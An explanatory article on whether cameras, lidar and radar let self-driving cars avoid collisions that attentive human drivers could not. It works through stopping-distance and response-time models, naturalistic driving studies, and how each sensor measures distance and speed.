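# All-round sensing in self-driving cars, and whether radar and lidar prevent collisions that human drivers could not avoid

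## What has to happen for a car to avoid being hit

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose automated system does all the driving within set conditions. It typically carries cameras, radar (which measures distance and closing speed from reflected radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). Together these sensors cover every direction at once, while a human driver looks one way at a time. How much this difference matters depends on what has to happen between the first sign of danger and contact. A slow, everyday case shows most of this sequence.

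A self-driving car is stopped in traffic six metres behind a delivery truck. The truck starts to reverse at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. If nothing changes, it will reach the car in four seconds.

To avoid being hit, the car must first detect the truck with at least one sensor. It must then track the truck by linking successive detections into a record of its position and speed, because a single camera image of a reversing truck looks much like one of a parked truck. Next, it must predict where the truck will be over the next few seconds. Measurements alone are not enough for this, because a driver who backs up one metre to pull round an obstacle and a driver who means to back up the whole street produce the same first second of motion. The system must also choose a manoeuvre, such as sounding the horn, backing away or steering out of the lane. Finally, the car must carry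 out the manoeuvre, which takes time and free space. If another vehicle is close behind, the car may only be able to sound its horn.

A failure at any step undermines the later ones, and a car can still be hit after the early steps succeed. In Las Vegas in 2017, a reversing truck hit an automated shuttle that had tracked it continuously and had been stationary for 11 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, a brief by US federal crash investigators. Radar and lidar directly affect detection and tracking. They help prediction only by supplying better measurements, and they cannot give the car more room to move.

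In some cars a human still does part of this work. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes a Level 4 system as one that does all the driving in certain circumstances and needs no human ready to take over, so anyone aboard counts as a passenger. Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), are Level 4. A Level 4 car may still have a test driver aboard, and its operation is called driverless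 only when it has none.

A car's level of automation determines who is responsible for avoiding a collision. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking, now common in ordinary cars, from its six levels because it acts only momentarily and leaves the driver in charge. From Level 3 upwards, the system is responsible for avoiding crashes. The SAE definition of the driving task, reproduced in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), includes detecting and classifying objects, planning and executing a response, signalling, and sounding the horn.

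### Who starts a conflict, and who must respond

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call the road user who makes an unexpected move the initiator and the one who must react the responder. Here the truck driver was the initiator and the car was the responder. These roles are separate from fault and right of way. They are meant to identify what would have prevented the crash. An initiator needed only to refrain from the move, while a responder needed to perceive it and act in time.

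Crash researchers also sort vehicles by which one struck the other, which differs from sorting them into initiators and responders. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) assigns the striking and struck roles by the geometry of the contact, never by fault, so a car hit from behind at a traffic light counts as struck even if the crash report blames it for stopping abruptly. Under Scanlon and colleagues' scheme, a car that stops without warning could be the initiator. The two schemes can also differ in a backing crash, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* defines as one in which either vehicle is reversing. A car that pulls into the gap behind a truck already backing towards a loading bay may be struck even though it made the surprising move. The number of self-driving cars that were struck is therefore only a rough guide to how often they were responders.

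A responder can avoid a collision by preventing a conflict or by reacting once one has arisen. Traffic researchers define a conflict as a situation in which road users approach each other so closely that they risk colliding unless someone changes course or speed. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) points out that, by this definition, every collision is a conflict until it becomes unavoidable. Conflict avoidance means driving so that the conflict never arises, for instance by keeping a longer following distance or slowing near a parked van that could hide a pedestrian. Collision avoidance means braking or steering urgently once a collision threatens. In their simulations, Scanlon and colleagues counted a response as urgent if the car braked harder than half the acceleration of gravity (about 4.9 m/s²) or turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second.

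For the car behind the truck, stopping ten metres back instead of six would have been conflict avoidance. Good sensing can help with this as well as with emergencies, because a car that detects a hazard early can slow gently, so there is no emergency to record. But much conflict avoidance, such as keeping to the speed limit and leaving a gap, requires only a driver with ordinary eyesight.

### Time to collision and stopping distance

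Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. For the truck it is 6 m divided by 1.5 m/s, or four seconds. The figure is right only if both speeds stay constant, and a vehicle that has just begun to move is usually gaining speed. If the truck starts from rest and accelerates backwards at 1 m/s², after one second it has covered half a metre and is moving at 1 m/s. The calculated time to collision is then 5.5 seconds, but because the truck keeps accelerating, it makes contact in about 2.5 seconds.

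When the car itself is moving, its stopping distance matters too:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

In this formula, v is the speed, t is the response time (the delay between the first sign of danger and the start of braking) and a is the deceleration. The car covers a distance of v·t before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while braking. As an example, a car might be travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and brake at 8 m/s². *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to sudden hazards, uses 8 m/s² as its limit for emergency braking, and Scanlon and colleagues derived a very similar value, 8.3 m/s², from human crashes and near-crashes. With the same tyres and brakes, a person and a computer can brake about equally hard, so the difference between them is in t.

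Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives t + v/(2a), the shortest time to collision at which the car can still stop before a stationary obstacle.

| Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Shortest time to collision that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 13.4 m | 11.2 m | about 25 m | 1.8 s |
| 0.3 s | 4.0 m | 11.2 m | about 15 m | 1.1 s |
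| 0 s (no vehicle achieves this) | 0 m | 11.2 m | about 11 m | 0.8 s |

The 1.0 second represents a driver who is watching the road, and the 0.3 second illustrates a fast automated response, not a measurement of any particular car. The 0.7-second difference means the slower-reacting car travels more than nine metres further before it brakes. At the point where the faster-reacting car stops, the other has been braking for less than two metres and is still travelling at about 27 mph.

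The last column also shows that the faster response turns a collision into a stop only if the obstacle appears between about 1.1 and 1.8 seconds ahead. Both cars stop if they have more warning than that, and both hit the obstacle if they have less, although the quicker car hits it at a lower speed. The range widens if the driver is looking elsewhere when the danger appears, because t is then longer than a second. A view in all directions ought to help most in such cases.

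Real emergencies differ from the formula in several ways. Brakes take time to reach full force. In the human data that Scanlon and colleagues used, deceleration builds up at 30 m/s³, which adds just under two metres to the stopping distance at 30 mph. The obstacle may also be moving. If the truck is reversing towards the car at 1.5 m/s, it covers four metres while the driver with the one-second response is stopping, so that driver needs nearly 29 metres instead of 25. And the truck may keep reversing after the car has stopped.

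A car can also avoid a collision by steering, which becomes more useful relative to braking as speed increases. Scanlon and colleagues capped sideways acceleration at 6.4 m/s², a limit also taken from human near-crashes. At that rate, a car needs at least 0.8 seconds to move two metres to the side. At 30 mph it travels between ten and eleven metres in that time, only slightly less than its braking distance. At 60 mph it travels about 21 metres, while braking to a stop would take 45 metres. Steering works only if the space alongside is empty, and a driver looking at the hazard ahead may not know whether it is.

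### What "unavoidable" can mean

The claim that a human could not have avoided a collision is ambiguous, and the answer about radar and lidar changes with the reading.

Saying that a human driver could not avoid a collision sometimes means only that the driver involved did not avoid it. Scanlon and colleagues studied fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and note that police reported many of the drivers as impaired. Others may have been drowsy or distracted without this being recorded. A self-driving car that avoids such a crash has done better than the driver involved, but a sober driver without radar might have avoided it too.

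A stricter reading is that an attentive driver would not have avoided the collision either. Regulators have largely settled on this comparison. UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, says an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable cases by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead estimates how likely such a driver would be to fail. Its worked examples are a vehicle ahead that brakes, one that cuts in and one that is travelling more slowly; none involves a reversing vehicle. The wider UN rules for automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected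 Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), also require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026).

The attentive driver in these comparisons is an idealisation. Waymo's version, the NIEON model, is an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, and the company's researchers say that no such person exists. Because this model driver is always looking the right way, it already has the main benefit that sensors on every side provide. A self-driving car that beats the model has shown that it responds faster or manoeuvres better, but the comparison hardly measures the benefit of its wider view.

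In the strictest sense, a collision is unavoidable if no vehicle could have avoided it, whatever was driving. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) formally defines a collision as preventable if, with the other vehicle's path held fixed, at least one way of driving would have avoided it. Nobody can test every way of driving, so the study replayed its computer-generated collisions with a single reference driving policy. That policy avoided 88.7% of them, which is a lower bound on the preventable share because another policy might have avoided more.

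Simpler tests rely on the braking formula, but they set the limit differently. *ReactBench-AD* treats a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the car's path would prevent it. Such cases appeared only when the look-ahead time was half a second, and they made up 22% of the samples from one data set and 28% from another. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which generates crash scenarios for testing, assumes gentler braking of 6.5 m/s² and adds a margin of 1.5 metres, but it also counts a collision as avoidable if the car had five metres of space to the side at any sampled moment shortly beforehand. If a car is boxed in on both sides with a truck bearing down on it, the collision is unavoidable under every such test in the last second, though it might have been avoidable under all of them ten seconds earlier. The claim that no vehicle could have avoided a collision therefore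 always depends on an unstated starting time and set of permitted manoeuvres.

Radar and lidar cannot prevent a collision that no vehicle could have avoided. They can help prevent collisions that the actual driver failed to avoid, but it is hard to tell what the sensors contribute beyond attentiveness. The open question is whether they can prevent collisions that were physically avoidable but that even an attentive driver would not have avoided. The available evidence comes from simulations, which can put a model of an attentive driver in the same emergency as the car, and from crash records, which can be used to compare driverless fleets with the human drivers actually on the road, including tired and drunk ones.

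In the United States, many of those records exist because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has since 2021 required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes that cause injury or certain property damage, if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Since June 2025, a minor collision between two vehicles that is likely to cause no more than $1,000 in damage needs reporting only if the self-driving car hit the other vehicle, so a truck that backs gently into a waiting self-driving car may not appear in the federal data.

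## How human drivers watch the road and respond

Even the attentive driver whom regulators use as a benchmark sees very little of the road sharply. Sharp sight comes from the fovea, a pit in the retina that covers about two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Thirty metres ahead, that is a patch about one metre across. In the rest of the field, which spans nearly 180 degrees, a driver can notice movement and large shapes but cannot read a number plate. Drivers compensate by moving their eyes. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022), a review of why people miss things in plain view, gives the length of a typical fixation (a pause of the gaze on one spot) as 200 to 250 milliseconds, or about four fixations a second.

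The useful field of view is the area from which a person can pick up information without moving the head or eyes. Its size depends on the target. To see a small object in a cluttered street, a driver must look much closer to it than to a large one on an empty road. Drivers also don't take in everything inside the field. Wolfe and colleagues give the example of a display with 17 letters inside it. At 20 items a second, the rate they find more plausible, a person could identify four or five of the letters in one fixation. At 40 to 50 a second, the highest rate they think anyone would propose, a person could identify 8 to 12.

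People detect fewer targets at the edge of their vision when they have to process two visual stimuli at once, according to *Transforming a Concept in a Tool*, and older people with an unusually large loss also drive markedly worse. The standard computer test measures processing speed rather than the area of the visual field. As *The functional relevance of visuospatial processing speed across the lifespan* explains, it keeps the targets in fixed positions and shortens the display until the person can no longer report them. Speed and area correlate strongly from person to person, so a low score indicates slow processing as much as a narrow field.

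Low scorers, particularly older ones, are 2.2 times as likely to have a crash in the next three years, according to earlier research cited in *Validation of a computerized driving simulator test of cognitive abilities*. *The Alabama VIP older driver study rationale and design* cites work linking a narrower field of attention to running red lights. It also notes that older drivers turn their heads further at junctions than middle-aged drivers do, possibly to compensate.

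A driver's useful field of view never reaches behind the car. Drivers glance at the mirrors and over their shoulders to see what is behind and beside them, and they also have to check the instruments. Each of these glances takes their eyes off the road ahead.

Roof pillars, door mirrors and the bonnet hide some places from drivers, however carefully they look. Hu and Cicchino (2026), in *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, used visibility measurements of 168 vehicle designs to study crashes with pedestrians in seven US states. When a car hit a pedestrian, the odds that it was turning left rather than going straight were 75.3% higher if its driver's-side blind zone exceeded 30% than if the blind zone was 20% or less. They found no significant link for right turns.

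The view close to the front has also worsened in some popular cars. *Longitudinal analysis of forward blind zone changes in popular vehicle models (1997-2023)* reports that SUVs lost up to 58% of their visibility within ten metres, while other vehicles lost 7% to 19%. The Honda CR-V had the largest drop, with drivers able to see 68% of that area in the 1997 model and 28% in the 2022 model, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2025).

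### Looking without seeing

After a collision with a motorcyclist, drivers often insist that they looked where the motorcyclist was but did not see anyone. Road safety researchers call this a "looked but failed to see" error. Wolfe and colleagues stress that poor eyesight does not explain it. In a well-known experiment, about half of the people counting passes in a ball game never noticed someone in a gorilla suit walking through the players. Even people searching for a particular letter typically miss it on 5% to 10% of trials.

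Drivers who do not expect to meet motorcycles are much less likely to see one, and drivers in places where motorcycles are common may be more likely to. Driving experience does not seem to help. Some researchers suspect that drivers sometimes see the motorcycle but forget it before they pull out. This is hard to settle by interviewing drivers after a crash, because those who forgot the motorcycle and those who never saw it would give the same account.

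Drivers can also miss or misjudge hazards because they are distracted, drowsy or impaired. A distracted driver may be looking at a phone, or may be facing the road and thinking about something else. A drowsy driver scans the road less and closes their eyes for longer. Alcohol and other drugs can slow or distort a driver's understanding of the road ahead even when they can see it clearly. Sensors on every side compensate for a driver's failure to look. Protection against the other failures comes from software that is not affected by fatigue or alcohol, whichever sensors it uses.

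### What cameras in ordinary cars have recorded

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers put cameras and other instruments in ordinary people's cars and record their everyday driving for months. The recordings show where drivers were looking just before a crash, which can rarely be established from police reports. The 100-Car Study, an early large example run by Virginia Tech, recorded 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes among 241 drivers over nearly two million miles (Virginia Tech, 2006).

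*The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) compared crashes and near-crashes with 20,000 six-second segments of uneventful driving drawn at random from the same study. Glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, while shorter totals did not raise it significantly. Visually or manually complex tasks tripled the risk, and drowsiness multiplied it by four to six. Drivers were doing something unrelated to driving in 54% of the uneventful segments, so distraction is common and usually has no consequences.

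Looking away to check mirrors or blind spots was associated with lower risk than normal driving, with an odds ratio of 0.45 (1 would mean no difference). Klauer and colleagues point out that drivers who check their mirrors are generally alert, so the figure partly reflects their alertness as well as the benefit of the glance. The study also had too few crashes to analyse alone, so its results rest mostly on near-crashes, in which somebody braked or swerved in time.

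A much larger study, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), removed that difficulty. It recorded more than 3,000 volunteers aged 16 to 98 in six US states, with cameras pointed at the road and at the driver's face and hands. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) describes an analysis of 905 crashes that involved injury or property damage. Distractions that take the eyes off the road more than doubled the risk of a crash compared with alert, attentive and sober driving. Driving while visibly angry, sad or agitated raised the risk nearly tenfold.

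Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015), in the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, examined rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 when its data were 20% to 30% complete. Like Klauer and colleagues, they found a statistically clear rise in risk only when drivers had looked away from the path ahead for more than two seconds in total, in this case within a six-second window. Texting had an odds ratio of 5.6, but there were so few cases that the true value could be anywhere from 2.2 to 14.5.

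Yet most of the crashes in the sample followed glances shorter than two seconds. Long glances are more dangerous, but they are rare, and a short one is enough to cause a crash if the situation changes quickly. Drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the car in front began to slow, and looked back too late. They had not been reckless by ordinary standards, but had wrongly judged that nothing would happen in the next second.

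This is the best evidence that continuous watching would prevent collisions, but it provides little evidence about watching in every direction, because the danger in rear-end crashes is straight ahead and one forward-facing sensor would have covered it. In some of the crashes, the driver had been looking at the road for the full 12 seconds beforehand. Victor and colleagues suggest that false expectations, short following distances or poor evasive manoeuvres may explain these crashes.

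### Response time as a build-up of surprise

Once a driver is looking at the danger, the outcome depends on how soon they start to brake or steer. A traditional approach assigns a standard response time to each kind of event. In one influential set of figures from 2000, the times are 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for expected events, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for sudden intrusions.

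The Waymo study *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that response time depends on the situation as much as on the driver. In its account, a driver always has some expectation of what will happen next. Evidence that contradicts this expectation accumulates until it crosses a threshold, and the driver then brakes or steers. A lower threshold produces faster responses but also more needless emergency stops.

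The account also defines when to start timing a driver's response. If two cars approach a red light and the one in front brakes, the driver behind expects it and may have begun to slow already, so timing the response from the brake lights would be meaningless. On an open motorway, the response is timed from the brake lights because the driver behind doesn't expect them.

To put numbers on this, Engström and colleagues took 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which an unimpaired driver was looking ahead. In each they marked the first surprising evidence, and then the moment when the image of the vehicle in front was growing by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) per second. By that point it should be obvious that the gap is closing. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time, and the best-fitting line was:

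response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Suppose a driver is following 20 metres behind a car 1.8 metres wide, at 30 mph. If the car in front brakes hard without warning, at 8 m/s², its image reaches the marked rate of growth after about 0.9 seconds, and the formula predicts a response after about 1.1 seconds. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², its image reaches that rate after about 2.5 seconds, and the formula predicts a response after about 1.8 seconds. A fixed response time of 1.25 seconds is therefore too long for the hard braking and too short for the gentle braking.

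The error affects which collisions count as unavoidable. When two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its brakes act. With a fixed response time of 1.25 seconds at 30 mph, that distance is nearly 17 metres, so a driver 15 metres back would crash. But at 15 metres the image of the car ahead grows faster, the formula predicts a response after about 0.9 seconds, and the driver stops with a couple of metres to spare. A fixed time therefore makes people look too slow in sudden emergencies, and any machine compared with them looks better than it should. In slowly developing conflicts, it makes people look too quick, as Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) also notes.

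The formula is a rough guide. Engström and colleagues tested it on the average response times from four driving-simulator studies, and it accounted for 62% of the variation between them. In the most urgent of the four, drivers took 1.04 seconds on average and the formula gave 0.94. In the least urgent, they took 3.16 seconds and it gave 2.36. The researchers had excluded five events in which the driver never responded, so the formula describes only drivers who reacted. It also covers only the timing of the response. Because earlier experiments had concentrated on timing, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to study which way drivers steer, and how well, in *Looking for an out*.

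With those reservations, we can apply the formula to the delivery truck that starts from rest six metres away and accelerates backwards at 1 m/s². The truck would hit the car after about 3.5 seconds. If the truck is 2.5 metres wide, a driver who is watching it should respond after about one second, which leaves 2.5 seconds to sound the horn or back away. A driver who glances at a phone just as the truck starts, and looks up two seconds later, sees the danger at once but still needs about 0.6 seconds to respond. That leaves less than a second, which is enough to sound the horn but hardly enough to select reverse and move.

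### Reading what other drivers intend

The driver behind the truck may get a warning before it moves, because a white reversing light comes on when someone selects reverse gear. If the light comes on a second before the truck moves, the surprising evidence starts a second earlier, and a driver who notices it can be reaching for the horn as the truck begins to roll. People use many similar cues. The front wheels of a parked car turn towards the traffic before the car pulls out, a driver's face shows whether they have seen you, and a courier who slams the rear doors and climbs into the cab is probably about to leave.

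Human drivers can also influence what other road users do. They can tap the horn to warn a reversing driver that somebody is there, or wave to settle who goes first on a narrow street. These exchanges rely on a shared understanding of what people in traffic usually want, which drivers develop over years in a particular place. Engström and colleagues remark that American and French drivers would probably bring somewhat different expectations to the same situation.

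The number of collisions such cues prevent is unknown. The SHRP 2 analysis offers indirect evidence that they help, because in most cases drivers did not look away while the gap to the vehicle in front was closing. They timed their glances by what they expected to happen, and were usually right. The same habit leads to a crash when the expectation is wrong. Cues also help only if the driver is looking in the right place, so a reversing light is no help to someone who is checking the other mirror.

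### Driver and machine compared

Human drivers judge an approach largely from how fast the other vehicle's image grows, not by measuring distance directly. This cue, which radar and lidar do not depend on, weakens quickly with distance. The image of a car 1.8 metres wide that is closing at 5 m/s grows by about 0.022 radians per second at 20 metres, but only a quarter as fast at 40 metres.

| | Attentive human driver | Self-driving car |
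|---|---|---|
| Field of view | Sharp over about two degrees, coarse over nearly 180; mirrors and head turns for the rest | Every direction at once, except where something blocks the sensors |
| Continuity | One place at a time, with lapses of attention | Continuous, without fatigue |
| Range measurement | Estimated, largely from the growth of the image | Measured directly by lidar and radar |
| Delay | About 0.6 seconds on average when danger is sudden and obvious, longer when evidence builds slowly | Computing and braking delays, plus any wait for clearer evidence |
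| Understanding of intent | Broad, drawing on faces, lights, gestures and local habits | Estimated from tracked motion and the cues its software can recognise |

The last two rows are connected. Like a human driver, a self-driving car needs a threshold for responding. If it brakes whenever a parked truck moves slightly, it will stop constantly and risk being hit from behind, but if it brakes only once the danger is certain, it loses much of its head start. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes that automated driving systems calculate surprise on board by comparing another road user's behavior with a model's prediction. This calculation can begin as soon as the truck moves, though a person who has noticed the reversing light may have begun to assess the situation earlier.

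## How cameras, lidar and radar cover every direction

To detect that a truck has begun to reverse, an automated system must measure the truck's position and speed many times a second, whichever side of the car the truck is on. A camera records what an object looks like but not how far away it is. Lidar measures distance but usually not speed. Radar measures both, but gives only a coarse picture of an object's shape.

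### Why a camera has to infer distance

A camera emits no signal of its own, so like the human eye it needs light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. *Super Sensors*, an article by the Hyundai-backed robotaxi developer Motional, makes the same comparison. Each pixel records the colour and brightness of the first thing in its line of sight, but not how far away it is. A car 1.8 metres wide at 50 metres therefore looks as wide in the image as a lorry 2.5 metres wide at 69 metres.

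Camera images are sharp. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced Waymo's public research dataset, which contains images 1,920 pixels wide that span 50.4 degrees. At 100 metres, a pixel near the middle of such an image covers about five centimetres, even after Waymo cropped and shrank the originals. A camera also records colour, so it is the only one of the three sensors that can register a traffic signal or a truck's reversing light.

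Software can infer distance from a camera image in several ways. It can recognise an object and assume its size, but if it assumes that a 2-metre-wide car is 1.8 metres wide, it will place the car at 45 metres instead of 50. It can also find where the wheels touch the road and calculate the distance from how far that point lies below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a point 50 metres ahead lies 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the car's nose dips by a tenth of a degree and the software does not allow for it, the estimate is wrong by about three metres.

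A third method estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras set side by side, since a nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one. The error grows with the square of the distance. With two of the dataset's cameras half a metre apart, a one-pixel mistake in matching the images puts the estimate out by 10 metres at 100 metres, 2.5 metres at 50 metres, and about 3.5 centimetres at six metres, where the delivery truck stands. Cameras' weakness in measuring distance is therefore mostly at long range, though whether cameras alone are good enough is a separate dispute.

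### Lidar and the time of flight

Lidar supplies its own light, usually infrared. It sends out a laser pulse and times the echo:

d = c·t/2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. Their product is divided by two because the pulse travels out and back. For an object 100 metres away, the round trip takes 0.67 microseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres, so centimetre accuracy requires timing to within a tenth of a nanosecond. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) describes lidar as much more accurate than cameras and radar at measuring distance.

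Each lidar pulse measures one point. A scanning system steers the beam through a series of horizontal and vertical angles, as *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes. The result is a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions. The gaps between the points widen with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the points are about 2 centimetres apart at 6 metres and about 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres.

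A lidar records fewer points on an object the farther away it is. *SCOPE* (2024), a simulated dataset built around models of real sensors, includes a typical lidar with 64 layers of beams that turns ten times a second and records 1.3 million points a second. That is about 2,000 points per layer in each turn, or one every 0.18 degrees. The layers span 26.8 degrees from top to bottom, so they are roughly 0.4 degrees apart. At this spacing, the back of a car would receive about a dozen points per turn at 100 metres and nearly 300 at 20 metres.

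The lidar's rotation rate also limits what it can record. If it sweeps ten times a second, a car closing at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) moves two metres between sweeps, and the lidar does not record the motion in between. A truck reversing at 1.5 m/s moves 15 centimetres in the same time.

An ordinary lidar does not measure speed, so software has to calculate it by comparing distances between sweeps. If each distance has a random error of two centimetres and the sweeps are a tenth of a second apart, the speed calculated from two sweeps has an error of nearly 0.3 m/s. Using more sweeps reduces the error but takes longer. Averaging over many points also reduces it. At six metres, thousands of points land on the back of a truck, so lidar can detect its first movement within a few sweeps. With only a dozen points on a distant car, the estimate takes longer to become reliable.

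Some newer designs, called frequency-modulated lidars, send a continuous beam instead of pulses and mix the returning light with a copy of the outgoing light. The difference in frequency between the two gives the distance, as *Scalable switched slab coupler based optical phased array on silicon nitride* (2022) explains. The target's motion also changes this difference, so the lidar can measure speed too.

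### Radar and the Doppler shift

Radar works on a similar principle, but with radio waves, usually at about 77 GHz in cars. Most automotive radars transmit chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the object's distance. If the frequency rises by 20 MHz every microsecond, for instance, the echo from an object 100 metres away differs from the outgoing signal by about 13 MHz. *RadarXFormer* (2026) explains that comparing successive chirps gives the object's speed, and comparing the signal across a row of antennas gives its direction.

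The speed measurement uses the Doppler effect. An approaching object compresses the waves that it reflects, raising their frequency by

Δf = 2vf/c

where v is the closing speed and f is the frequency of the radar. At 77 GHz this comes to about 513 Hz for each metre per second. A truck reversing at 1.5 m/s produces a shift of 770 Hz, and a car closing at 20 m/s one of about 10,300 Hz. To pick out a shift of 51 Hz, which corresponds to a speed of 0.1 m/s, the radar has to listen for about a fiftieth of a second. It can therefore register that a truck has started to creep backwards without waiting for the truck to cover a measurable distance.

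This advantage applies only to motion directly towards or away from the radar. Software must work out sideways motion from successive positions, geometry or other sensors (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*). A truck backing straight towards the car is therefore an ideal target, but a swerving vehicle may not be. If a car 20 metres ahead and one lane to the left (3.5 metres) matches the self-driving car's speed and drifts towards its lane at 1 m/s, only about 0.17 m/s of that drift is along the line to the radar. If the same car drifts in from directly alongside, a radar on that side measures the full 1 m/s.

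Two radars can recover some of the information about sideways motion that a single radar misses, because each measures speed along a different line. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses two identical units a fixed distance apart. However, their readings differ only slightly, by 0.05 m/s if the radars are one metre apart and a vehicle 20 metres ahead is moving sideways at 1 m/s.

Radar also has poor angular resolution. The smallest angle at which it can separate two objects is roughly its wavelength (3.9 millimetres at 77 GHz) divided by the width of its row of antennas. For a row 10 centimetres wide, that is about 2.2 degrees, or nearly four metres at a distance of 100 metres, so two cars side by side at that distance may appear as one. A conventional radar, whose antennas all lie in a horizontal row, cannot measure an object's height. Newer 4D radars measure height as well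 as distance, horizontal direction and speed.

According to Wu and colleagues, 4D radar produces sparser and less complete point clouds than lidar. It has a longer range and works better in bad weather, though rain can still affect it. Part of the sparseness comes from the software, which usually filters out background noise by discarding echoes below a threshold, and so also loses weak echoes from real objects. Radio waves can also bounce off several surfaces before they return, which creates false objects.

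| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it emits | Nothing | Laser light | Radio waves |
| What it measures directly | Direction, brightness and colour | Distance and direction | Distance, closing speed and approximate direction |
| What software must infer | Distance and speed | Speed, except in frequency-modulated designs | Sideways speed and detailed shape |
| Finest detail at 100 m in the examples above | 5 cm | 35 cm | About 4 m |

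### Leaving no gap around the car

A single camera or radar covers only part of the car's surroundings, so designers arrange several with overlapping views. In SCOPE, each camera spans 110 degrees and points 90 degrees away from its neighbour, so adjacent views overlap by 20 degrees at each corner.

This arrangement covers every direction far from the car but leaves gaps close to it, because the cameras are in different places. If one camera is in the middle of the front bumper and another is on the left side of the car, 0.9 metres from the centre line and 1.5 metres behind the bumper, their views begin to overlap only about four metres to the left of the centre line. Neither camera covers the wedge of road between that point and the front left corner of the car, even though their angles of view overlap by 20 degrees. Wider lenses, more cameras or sensors at the corners can close the gap.

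A lidar on the roof has a different blind spot, because the car's body blocks its downward view. Suppose the lidar is two metres above the road and the front edge of the bonnet is one metre high and 2.4 metres ahead of the lidar. The lowest beam to clear the bonnet reaches the road 2.4 metres in front of the car. At 1.2 metres in front of the car, the lidar misses anything less than half a metre tall, such as a fallen cyclist or the tow bar of a reversing trailer. The bonnet of an ordinary car blocks the driver's view in much the same way.

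Short-range sensors around the bumpers and sides cover this zone. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) describes five lidars in Waymo's dataset. The one on the roof has 64 beams and covers the full circle out to 75 metres. The other four, at the front, the rear and each side, have 200 beams each and a taller field of view, but reach only 20 metres. Waymo cut off the data at these distances before releasing it, according to *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024), so they are not the limits of the hardware. The roof lidar is still the long-range sensor and the other four are the short-range ones, which matter more in a slow backing conflict. The dataset's five cameras face forwards and sideways and together span at most 252 degrees, so researchers who use the dataset to study a vehicle approaching from behind have to rely on the lidar.

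Sensors can also block one another's view. Waymo (2020) said it had chosen the position and housing of each sensor in its fifth-generation hardware to prevent this.

### What Waymo and Zoox put on their cars

Waymo says its fifth-generation system, fitted to Jaguar I-PACE cars, has 29 cameras. According to the company, the long-range cameras can pick out pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. Perimeter cameras work with short-range lidars to identify objects close by, and peripheral cameras look past a truck ahead to check whether it is safe to overtake. One lidar on the roof covers the full circle, and four others cover the area close to the car. Waymo puts the range of its lidar at over 300 metres and says its radar can detect objects that are moving, barely moving or stopped. Detecting barely moving objects is the most important of these radar capabilities in the first moments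 of a backing conflict.

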